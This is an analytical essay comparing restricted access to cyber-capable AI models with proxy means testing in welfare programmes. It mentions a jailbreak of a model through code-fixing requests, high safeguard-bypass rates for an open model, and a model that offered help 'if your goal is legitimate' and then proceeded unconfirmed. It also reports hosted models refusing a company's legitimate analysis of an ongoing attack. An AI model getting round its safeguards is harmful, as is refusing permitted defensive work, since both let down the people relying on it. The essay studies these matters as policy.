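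### A short list and a head start

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't intend to release generally. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

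The case for so few users starts with what the model could do. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also chained several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

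With a capability like that, even a few misusers may be too many. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people apply under a wide scheme and one in 5,000 is a misuser, which makes 20 in total. Even an impressive check that catches nine out of ten misusers would admit two. If one of them can write a self-spreading attack on a common operating system, the other users' honesty does little to reduce the harm. A narrow scheme limited to fifty famous organisations would probably include none that would misuse the capability as an organisation, but they employ many people, and any insider or thief with a login is a risk.

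The second part of the argument is that a few defenders can protect everyone else. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the repair also protects a dentist's office where nobody has heard of Mythos. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in June when it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

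This way of choosing users largely avoids the proxy problem. Anthropic picked partners by how much damage an attack on them would do, which an outsider can estimate from how many customers they have. It also had to judge their honesty and security, but that is easier with Apple than with an unknown firm that has two certified testers.

The third part of the case is timing. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months of June, and thought they might release them without safeguards. If Anthropic is right, the excluded organisations go without access only temporarily, and in return the software they run gets safer before attackers can use similar models. The first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June.

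The general strategy is called differential access, which means distributing a capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It doesn't require a short list of users. A developer could promote a weak model to everybody, check the users of a stronger one, and reserve the short list for capabilities that would let a criminal gang act like a well-funded state. Two people could accept all of Anthropic's reasoning and still disagree about how many users should have access to Mythos, because they judge the model's capabilities differently.

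The argument also has weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. That weakens the case for adding thousands of people who would find more, but it also means that defenders lose part of their head start while known flaws wait to be fixed. The head start was also short, at least against the nearest rival. By late June, OpenAI had called its own GPT-5.6 Sol competitive with Mythos on a key cybersecurity benchmark, though it held that model back as well. And Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities, about a thousand times as many as it had given access.

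A short list also gives a good deal of power to whoever draws it up. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the best model may find flaws that its rivals can't. Axios also noted that selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release.

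### The US government as gatekeeper

On 2 June 2026, hours after Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Otto reported for CyberScoop that the order set up a voluntary framework under which developers submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need a way to establish their users' nationality.

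Nationality is also a proxy, and a much cruder one than a security certificate. Screening by nationality excluded allied defenders along with hostile spies, and because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, American defenders lost access too.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) traced the concern partly to Amazon, which had found a way to make Fable write demonstrations of how a flaw works. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. The officials and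 the security professionals disagreed about whether nearly the same requests were dangerous, much as Wybitul would predict.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Its organiser, Facebook's former head of security Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions slow patching, split teams and push people towards workarounds that are harder to see. By August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again.

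On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited initial access to GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had cleared. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the system a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. Without published criteria, officials could favour one company over another, and the loser would have no appeal or other legal recourse. Anthropic's objection was narrower. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent, technically grounded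 process set out in law.

The administration cited national security as its reason, and Roytburg and Nolan describe its aim as keeping these capabilities from criminals and hostile states. Its closest answer on licensing is the executive order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports this disclaimer but concludes that a licensing system exists in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A government may have good reasons to keep its threat intelligence secret, but they apply less to the criteria for approving a hospital.

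### What has converged since April

The two companies' programmes now look more alike than their principles did. OpenAI has always been more restrictive than its April statement sounds. In that statement, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, then its most permissive model, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview, and it now reserves its Red tier for organisations, with few exceptions.

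Anthropic moved the other way. It published lists of accepted evidence in October, opened its lowest tier to individuals, and included Mythos models in every tier. The original short list remains only as the Specialized tier, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant.

Anthropic can also help people without giving them direct access to the model. The greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers of its Claude Security product can have Mythos scan their company's code, list flaws and suggest repairs, but can't ask it for an exploit. Hosted tools can also reach more people than a freely downloadable model, according to Carter and Butchello, because users need less expertise and no computers of their own. If products like this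 work well, fewer defenders will need to pass a screening, and most of the remaining applicants will be people who want to attack something, with or without permission.

### Where they still disagree

Wide verification depends on proxies, such as certificates and registrations, that predict good behaviour. Its supporters have given reasons to expect identity checks to deter misuse, but no measurements, and Anthropic's expansion doesn't provide any. The company attributes the expansion to better classifiers and safeguards, which limit what an approved user can do, and hasn't claimed to have become better at telling which users are honest. The convergence is therefore weak evidence that these proxies predict good behaviour.

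The two sides also disagree about how much is lost when a legitimate user is refused. For OpenAI, every legitimate defender without access is a loss. In the Glasswing view, most of that loss disappears when the supplier patches the product. This is persuasive for a dentist's office running Windows, but much less so for a water company with old control software that no supplier on the list maintains, or for a firm that tests other people's systems. The June suspension showed that security professionals valued the models highly, but it removed everyone's access at once, so it provides little evidence of how much is lost by turning away one more applicant.

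Proposals differ on who should decide. OpenAI would leave as much as possible to published criteria. Feldman and colleagues would rely on research institutions, with federal vetting of individuals for the riskiest models. This resembles the US programme for dangerous pathogens, in which the government sets the rules and screens people while laboratories control daily access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public- and private-sector members might eventually run projects like Glasswing. None of these arrangements is in place for the most capable cyber models. The companies choose their own users and the government intervenes when it is worried, so a rejected applicant may not know which of them refused.

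## The case against screening by identity

Anthropic, OpenAI and the researchers who want institutions to vouch for users all assume that someone should sort applicants. Some writers on AI would instead stop sorting users by who they are, much as universalists in welfare would stop sorting households by predicted poverty.

### The universalist argument in welfare

*Exclusion by Design*, by Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, says that proxy means tests usually have targeting errors of more than 50 per cent and that their selections are arbitrary. Two families who live in much the same way can get different results because one has a gas stove, and neither can see why. Communities that regard the test as a lottery dislike it, which should worry a government that needs villagers to answer its surveys honestly.

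The universalist alternative is to pay everyone in a broad category that officials can check easily, such as young children or people over 60. A poor family in the category then can't lose its payment because its roof makes it look better off than it is. Save the Children's *Proxy means testing* gives the example of Myanmar, where the charity was helping the government phase in support for all pregnant women and children under two.

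The usual reply is that a fixed budget spread over more people pays each of them less. Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 300 of them poor, and $30,000 a month to give away. Its PMT misses half the poor. Half of all households have a young child, including 210 of the poor ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| Who gets paid | Households paid | Payment each | Poor households reached | Money reaching the poor |
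|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the PMT selects | 300 | $100 | 150 | $15,000 |
| Those with a young child | 500 | $60 | 210 | $12,600 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | $30 | 300 | $9,000 |

The universal payment reaches every poor household, but the poor as a group get much less than under the PMT. If a share H of households is poor, an equal payment to every household gives the poor a share H of the budget. A PMT gives them a share 1 − e, where e is its inclusion error rate. The PMT therefore gives the poor more whenever e is below 1 − H, which is 70 per cent in this district.

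Targeting has less advantage over a universal payment where more people are poor. *Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the World Bank book by Grosh and colleagues, puts Tanzania's poverty rate at 47 per cent. If half the households selected by a PMT there were not poor, the programme would send 50 per cent of its budget to the poor, compared with 47 per cent for a universal payment, and would also have to pay for the survey. But social assistance covered only 13 per cent of Tanzanians, so spreading the same money over everyone would leave each household with very little.

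*Measurement and Interpretation* also argues against counting all errors equally. Confusing a household at the 19th percentile of living standards with one at the 21st is common but does little harm, while confusing one at the 5th with one at the 60th is rarer but serious.

*Measurement and Interpretation* argues that a poor household left out by mistake is no worse off than if the programme had been too small to reach it. Universalists disagree, and Save the Children cites World Bank evidence from the Philippines, where a cash programme that used a proxy means test probably raised the price of perishable, protein-rich foods. Stunting fell among children whose families received the money and rose among those whose families did not.

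The budget may not be fixed either. Save the Children concedes that universal support costs more at first and needs political backing, but considers it affordable. In the invented district, the budget would have to rise to $50,000 before an equal payment to everyone gave the poor as much in total as the PMT does. Voters might be more willing to fund a universal benefit, since more of them would receive it.

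### Giving everyone the capability

In AI, one kind of universalist would give everyone the capability. The most practical way is to release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts such models, predicts that in AI cybersecurity "probably open models will be kings", The Next Web reported.

Delangue has a commercial interest in this, but he also had recent experience. When AI agents attacked his company in July 2026, hosted models refused to analyse the evidence, so his staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and attack data in-house, which no access programme for a hosted model can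 do.

ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* argues that nobody can identify the next target in advance, so more organisations should have cyber-capable models before they need them. This is a good objection to short lists. A list based on predicted need can go out of date, as a poverty score does.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier goes further in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calling it futile to limit models to selected users. Most controls apply in only one country, and they don't affect models that people run themselves. He sees no way to enable defence without also enabling attack, and concludes that defenders need the best AI available. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues more narrowly that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging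 Face of the tool that worked.

Universal access makes sense if misusers can get something almost as good elsewhere, and if defenders turn the capability into protection at least as fast as attackers turn it into damage. The second condition is doubtful even for software, because Anthropic's partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. It is more doubtful for biology, because protecting people from a new virus means developing, testing and distributing a vaccine, while a software company can sometimes ship a patch within days. Delangue and Schneier are both writing about cyber defence, and their arguments don't transfer easily to pathogens.

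### Giving everyone the same restrictions

The other kind of universalist would apply the same restrictions to all users and use safeguards to assess each request. Nobody would have to submit a passport or name an employer, and there would be no accounts with special access for thieves to steal.

For this to work, safeguards must be hard to bypass, and each request and its context must contain enough evidence to tell harmful work from harmless work. The first condition looks achievable, at least for hosted models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. However, Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a determined attacker would try more than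 simple techniques.

The second condition is harder to meet, because even a safeguard that nobody can bypass may block the wrong people. Hugging Face found that the hosted models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

Biology has the same difficulty. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests models on practical laboratory questions about especially dangerous human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the test, GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused 0.1 per cent. OpenAI had switched off a separate content filter for the GPT-5.5 test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A company with uniform restrictions has to be equally strict with vaccine researchers and anonymous strangers. Asking users about their intentions doesn't help much. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 offered to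 help "if your goal is legitimate" and then carried on as though the user had confirmed it.

Uniform restrictions would work better if safeguards could check facts about the task. A company could require users to prove they control a test server before the model helps attack it, for instance by placing a code there for the model to read. Everyone would face the same rule, and criminals would usually fail it. But a question about viral proteins can't be checked this way, because there is no owner whose permission would show that answering is acceptable.

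### When a refused user can download a substitute

Schneier's claim that selective access is futile depends on how good the alternatives are. Let h(C) be the harm that a misuser would do with the closed model and h(O) the harm that the same person would do with the best open one. Refusing this person prevents only

h(C) − h(O).

If the open model is nearly as good as the screened one, screening stops very little misuse, but honest applicants still have to fill in the forms.

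However, the same subtraction applies to honest applicants. If b is the benefit from a legitimate user's work, the loss from refusing that user is b(C) − b(O), which also shrinks as open models improve. Hugging Face, for example, was refused help but could still investigate. A good substitute therefore makes screening matter less to both groups, and we need a further reason to conclude that the burden falls mainly on people who comply. Some reasons are plausible. A bank might forbid its staff to use Chinese models, a rule criminals don't face, and a hospital might not have anyone who can set one up.

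Price is unlikely to deter them either. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model.

### How far open models lag in cyber

Those tests come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the institute's first public estimate of the gap. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and on the network it matched those released just under seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

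CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 had similar cyber abilities to a closed model released four months earlier.

The most recent estimate is from October and covers GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on a cyber index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the same figure. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests. AISI measured the time between two models' releases, whereas Epoch seems to have counted back from October, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened.

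A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that Schneier said in August rivalled its American competitors, had scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The newer GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

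The closed models have also improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer, failed every time. GLM-5.3 scores slightly below closed models from April, so it would probably fail too.

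Refusing a misuser access to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore withholds capabilities that no downloadable model can yet match, so the substitutes argument is weak in this case. It is much stronger for tasks that GLM-5.3 does well. A tier that was worth restricting in April may no longer be by the following winter, so companies have a reason to loosen restrictions on older models as open ones catch up.

AISI and Schneier work from similar estimates of the lag. Schneier dismisses an advantage of a few months, but AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare, much as Anthropic did when it argued for a head start.

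### How far open models lag in biology

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for biology, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other capabilities. The closest substitutes are estimates of overall capability. In December 2025, AISI cited external data that put open models four to eight months behind. Epoch later estimated a gap of about four months, though the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* pointed out that Epoch used a generous definition of catching up.

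In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's test of practical virology. If open models catch up in biology as quickly as they do in general, which is a guess, one would match it between August and December. The open model's safeguards might also be weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with, and anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards. A few months' delay probably also helps less when the defence is a vaccine.

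### Screening without a budget

Under a fixed budget, reducing inclusion errors also helps reduce exclusion errors. *Measurement and Interpretation* contrasts this with a programme that can already afford to pay all the poor. In such a programme, removing a household that is not poor saves money but doesn't bring in anyone the programme had missed.

Access screening resembles the second programme. Refusing a misuser does not free resources for a hospital, and stricter evidence requirements will usually also keep out some honest applicants. Computing power is limited, but companies can ration it by price without asking about users' intentions. The main objection to universal cash payments therefore has no counterpart in AI.

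The case for screening has to rest on harm alone, because an AI company has no budget that forces it to turn users away. A welfare agency with money for 300 of 1,000 households has to turn away 700 even if its formula is no better than a lottery, but an AI company's screening is justified only if it keeps misusers out. The harm can be very large, since one misuser might shut down a hospital, whereas a wrongly included household costs a welfare agency one family's payments.

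If certificates and registrations carried no information about intent, and identity checks deterred nobody, the company would do best to treat all applicants alike. It would release a capability to everyone if the expected benefit across the whole pool exceeded the expected harm, and to no one otherwise. Under that rule, it would probably release help with finding flaws in one's own code and withhold help with making a virus more transmissible.

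## How accurate proxy means tests are

AI companies haven't published data on how well their proxies work. Economists have measured how well a proxy means test separates poor households from the rest, but they still argue about the results. Del Ninno and Mills, writing for the World Bank in 2015, claimed that the method "can accurately and cost-effectively target the chronic poor". Kidd and colleagues quote this claim and reply that "lottery" is a reasonable description of the method.

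The evidence comes from simulations and studies of running programmes. In a simulation, analysts apply the formula to a survey that also recorded what each household consumed, and count the households it puts on the wrong side of the cut-off. No programme is carried out, so nearly all of the error comes from the formula. Studies of running programmes use surveys in which households report whether they receive the payment. The errors they measure therefore also include those caused by other problems, such as enumerators never finding some homes.

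### Errors in simulations

In a study for the Australian government, Kidd and Wylde simulated PMTs with survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. They built a formula for Rwanda in the usual way and used existing formulas for the other three countries. They assumed that a programme with places for 10 per cent of households aimed to reach exactly the poorest 10 per cent, and likewise for programmes of other sizes.

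This assumption makes the exclusion and inclusion error rates equal. In Bangladesh, both were 46 per cent when the programme covered a fifth of households. It missed 46 of every 100 households it was meant to reach, and their places went to better-off ones.

The exclusion and inclusion error rates differ when a programme has more or fewer recipients than intended households. In a simulation for Mongolia, the exclusion error was 42 per cent and the inclusion error was 38 per cent. Once the programme was running, the figures were 21 and 57 per cent. These rates imply nearly twice as many recipients as households in the target group. Kidd and Wylde attribute the change to weak administration, which let in far more households than planned, and not to better selection.

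The table's last column gives the range Kidd and Wylde found across their four countries. The other two error columns are calculations for comparison.

| Share of households covered | Exclusion error of a lottery | Exclusion error of an idealised formula | Exclusion error in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 64–75% |
| 10% | 90% | 53% | 57–71% |
| 20% | 80% | 43% | 44–55% |
| 30% | 70% | 36% | 35–43% |
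| 40% | 60% | 30% | 27–38% |

The simulated errors are probably too low. Kidd and colleagues point out that analysts usually test a formula on the same survey they used to fit its weights, and the formula would do worse on new households.

Who qualifies also depends on the analyst's choices, and the error rate doesn't show how much. When Kidd and Wylde counted each child as half an adult instead of a whole one, the overall error rate hardly changed, but the decision changed for 8 to 12 per cent of target households in Rwanda and Indonesia, and for more than 16 per cent in Bangladesh. Adding more traits to the Indonesian formula changed the decision for 11 to 13 per cent. No option is clearly right, so some families qualify only because an analyst chose one reasonable method over another.

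### Why errors rise as the target group shrinks

The share of poor households missed rises as coverage shrinks partly because of arithmetic. A lottery that covers 5 per cent of households misses 95 per cent of the poorest 5 per cent, while one that covers 40 per cent misses 60 per cent of the poorest 40 per cent. Any imperfect method has the same tendency.

The idealised formula shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that the score and the logarithm of consumption jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to two variables, and that the score explains half the variation in consumption, which is typical of real PMTs. The correlation ρ between them is then √0.5, or about 0.71. If the programme covers a share H of households, its exclusion error is

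e = 1 − Φ₂(z, z; ρ) ÷ H

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share H of households below it, and Φ₂ is the probability that a household's score and its consumption both fall below that point. The formula's error doubles from 30 to 60 per cent as coverage falls from 40 to 5 per cent, even though it predicts consumption equally well whatever the size of the programme.

When a programme is for the poorest 40 per cent, many of the intended households are so far below the cut-off that they qualify even if the formula overestimates their consumption. A much larger share are close to the cut-off when the programme is for the poorest 5 per cent, so a modest overestimate is enough to exclude them. There are also 19 better-off households for each intended one, so if the formula underestimates the consumption of even a small fraction of the better-off households, they take many of the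 places.

The formulas in the simulations mostly did worse than the idealised one, especially in small programmes. Indonesia's formula explains only 37 per cent of the variation, which accounts for some of the gap. Kidd and Wylde also found that scores bunch together among the poorest households, because a short list of traits varies less than consumption does. For example, a poor family and a destitute one may both have a dirt floor and no fridge.

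A proxy can be quite informative about a rare trait and still miss most of the people who have it, as happens in small programmes. At 5 per cent coverage, the simulated PMTs reached 25 to 36 per cent of the intended households, five to seven times as many as a lottery would. At 40 per cent coverage, they reached 62 to 73 per cent, but this was less than twice as many as a lottery would reach.

### Errors in running programmes

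Kidd and Athias (2020), in *Hit and Miss*, used household surveys to assess 42 schemes, 19 of which select people with a PMT, in 25 countries. They subtracted the payment from each recipient household's consumption or income, then ranked households from poorest to richest. If a scheme reached 18 per cent of households, they assumed it was meant for the poorest 18 per cent, so that households left out because of a small budget would not count as selection errors.

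The 19 PMT schemes excluded an average of 60 per cent of their intended recipients. The table lists some of them. Coverage is a share of the group that each scheme serves, such as families with children, and the last column shows how a lottery of the same size would perform.

| Scheme | Coverage | Exclusion error | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, Asignaciones Familiares | 45% | 29% | 55% |
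| Philippines, Pantawid | 23% | 48% | 77% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 20% | 69% | 80% |
| Mexico, Prospera | 18% | 54% | 82% |
| Peru, Juntos | 16% | 46% | 84% |
| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support Programme | 8% | 73% | 92% |
| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | 7% | 82% | 93% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 96% | 93% |
| Ghana, Livelihood Empowerment Against Poverty | 1% | 95% | 99% |

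Larger schemes had lower errors here too, with a correlation of −0.80 between coverage and exclusion. But errors vary widely among schemes of similar size. Peru's error is lower than that of any of the four simulated countries at 15 per cent coverage, while Kenya's is well above the simulated range at 20 per cent. Guatemala's scheme did slightly worse than random selection would have. These differences suggest that administration matters about as much as the formula, although the schemes also differ in their surveys and in how unequal their populations are.

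Surveys of existing programmes can also overstate the selection error. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* points out that these surveys often take place well after officials assessed the households. A family that was poor when it registered but has since had a good year looks like an inclusion error, even if the original decision was correct.

The results also depend on how researchers measure poverty and whom they count as intended recipients. Georgia's Targeted Social Assistance excludes about 50 per cent of its target group when analysts rank households by consumption, but about 66 per cent when they use income. For Mexico's Oportunidades, a 2007 study reported an exclusion error of 70 per cent and an inclusion error of 36 per cent. These rates imply that the programme covered fewer than half as many households as the study counted as intended recipients, so even perfect selection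 would have excluded more than half of that group.

### Households that nobody surveyed

A formula can score a household only if somebody has collected its details. For Indonesia's Unified Database, a register set up in 2012 to serve several welfare programmes, officials surveyed only some of the population to limit costs. They used the 2010 census to predict which households were poor and drew up a list of about 27 million to visit. Local communities removed 7.7 million that they considered not poor and added 8.4 million others. About 2.6 million had moved away or could not be found, which left about 25 million households in the register.

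Bah, Bazzi and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the Poor vs. Measuring their Poverty*, matched this register with an independent survey that recorded household spending. This let them separate misenumeration, where a poor household never gets onto the register, from misclassification, where it does but the formula misjudges it. They then simulated several improvements:

- Surveying every household would reduce the exclusion of the poorest 10 per cent by about a third.
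- Surveying everyone in the poorest half of regions, and keeping the existing method elsewhere, would help less.
- Keeping the register as it was but improving the ranking, by adding data on valuable possessions that are hard to observe, would reduce exclusion by only 2 to 10 per cent.

These are relative reductions, so cutting an exclusion error of 45 per cent by a third would bring it to 30 per cent. The survey covered only part of Indonesia, so the results may not hold for the whole country.

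Earlier Indonesian cash programmes had the same problem in a more extreme form. In 2005 and 2008, enumerators relied mostly on village leaders to choose which households to survey. They surveyed so few that nearly all of them qualified. Eligibility therefore depended mostly on the village leaders' choices rather than the formula.

Surveying everyone costs more, but Bah and colleagues estimate that in their study districts the extra cost would be about 11 per cent of the additional benefits the poorest 30 per cent would receive each year. Even an attempted full census misses people, as in Pakistan, where enumerators interviewed 85 per cent of households.

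If access screening works similarly, telling eligible people that a programme exists may reduce exclusion more than refining the list of accepted certificates.

### Errors in the data behind the score

The simulations treat the consumption recorded in a survey as accurate. But families forget purchases, and their answers depend on how the interviewer asks. Some of the resulting errors are random, but households that consume more also tend to understate their consumption, while those that consume less tend to overstate it. This pattern biases the weights in a formula fitted to the data.

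Gazeaud (2020), in *A very poor means test?*, measured how less reliable consumption data affects targeting, using an experiment in Tanzania that had randomly assigned more than 4,000 households to eight versions of the consumption questionnaire. He compared PMTs built from the less reliable versions with one built from the most reliable. When he defined poverty as living on less than $1.25 a day, the less reliable data increased targeting errors by 10 to 34 per cent. When he defined the poor as the bottom 30 per cent, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

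The difference arises because the reporting mistakes distort households' measured consumption but largely preserve their ranking. The mistakes therefore matter less for a programme that takes the lowest-scoring 30 per cent than for one that admits everyone below a fixed level of consumption. Kidd and Wylde, like Kidd and Athias, judge programmes by rank, so this bias probably has little effect on their figures.

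Enumerators also make mistakes. In Indonesia's 2011 survey, they filled in an average of 14.7 per cent of the boxes on the form incorrectly, and more than 37 per cent in one area.

Correct decisions also go out of date quickly. Kidd and colleagues followed a sample of Ugandan households that a simulated PMT had correctly placed in the poorest fifth in 2011. By 2013, only 55 per cent would still have been correct selections. About 38 per cent had left the poorest fifth and 21 per cent had scores above the cut-off, with some in both groups. Part of this change may be reporting error, because a family that understates its consumption in one survey and reports it accurately in the next will seem to have become richer.

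### Selection by neighbours

Formulas make so many mistakes that villagers might do better at identifying the poor. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) tested this in a field experiment in Indonesia. Some communities used a PMT, others held meetings where villagers ranked every household from richest to poorest, and a third group used a hybrid of the two.

The PMT was slightly more accurate than the other methods. When the researchers defined poverty as living on less than $2 a day, the PMT misclassified 30 per cent of households and the other methods 33 per cent, according to *Effectively Targeting Anti-Poverty Programs in Indonesia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in field experiments. The researchers projected that the PMT and community selection would reduce poverty by similar amounts in a national programme.

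Kidd and colleagues describe the same experiment much less favourably. They say that the PMT excluded 51 per cent of its target group, the poorest 30 per cent. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. If a share H of all households is poor, and the programme has exactly that many places, then wrongly excluded households make up He of the population and wrongly included ones make up another He. The share of all households that the method misclassifies is therefore

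2He = 2 × 0.30 × 0.51 ≈ 0.31

A lottery would misclassify 42 per cent of households. Paying nobody would misclassify only the poor, who are 30 per cent of households, so it would look as accurate as the PMT. The share of all households misclassified is therefore an unreliable measure of accuracy when most people are outside the target group. On the same assumptions, the 33 per cent figure for community selection implies an exclusion error of about 55 per cent.

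Villagers were more satisfied with community selection than with the PMT, and community selection was better at choosing households that considered themselves poor. Alatas and colleagues found no sign that powerful families had captured the process. They concluded that communities had a different idea of poverty, so some of the community's "errors" were probably deliberate. Villagers may know that a widow with a solid roof has nobody to support her, and count her as poor although her recorded consumption is above the poverty line.

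Satisfaction also depends on who is answering. In Pakistan, 58 per cent of people who received payments from the Benazir programme thought its selection was accurate and fair, compared with 17 per cent of non-recipients.

Community selection has a mixed record elsewhere. In Kidd and Athias' data, Vietnam's Poor List, which uses community selection, covered 11 per cent of households and had an exclusion error of 49 per cent, among the best results for a scheme of that size. But two Ethiopian schemes with slightly lower coverage excluded 80 and 87 per cent of their intended recipients. Brazil's Bolsa Família, which asked families about their income and gave each municipality a quota, had an exclusion error of 44 per cent at 14 per cent coverage, lower than any PMT of similar size. Kidd and Athias conclude that no method of targeting the poor is clearly superior to the others.

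In Kidd and Athias's study, the four universal schemes excluded only 1 to 8 per cent of their intended recipients. Kidd and Athias take this as a strong argument for universal benefits, which Kidd has long supported. But most of the difference comes from coverage, since a scheme that pays nearly everyone can't exclude many people. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a larger budget can achieve than of PMTs being worse than other ways to ration a small one.

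### Near misses and gross mistakes

The World Bank's main defence of targeting is that many errors are near misses. Leite and Kanth's chapter of *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* uses an imaginary economy of ten people to show how simply counting errors can mislead. The four poorest have incomes of $6, $8, $11 and $15, the richest has $100, and the poverty line is $20. The government can afford to help two people and wants to reach the poorest two.

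If the programme pays the people with $8 and $11, both error rates are 50 per cent. They would also be 50 per cent if it paid the people with $8 and $100, which is a much worse result. If it pays those with $11 and $15, both error rates are 100 per cent, even though all the money goes to poor people.

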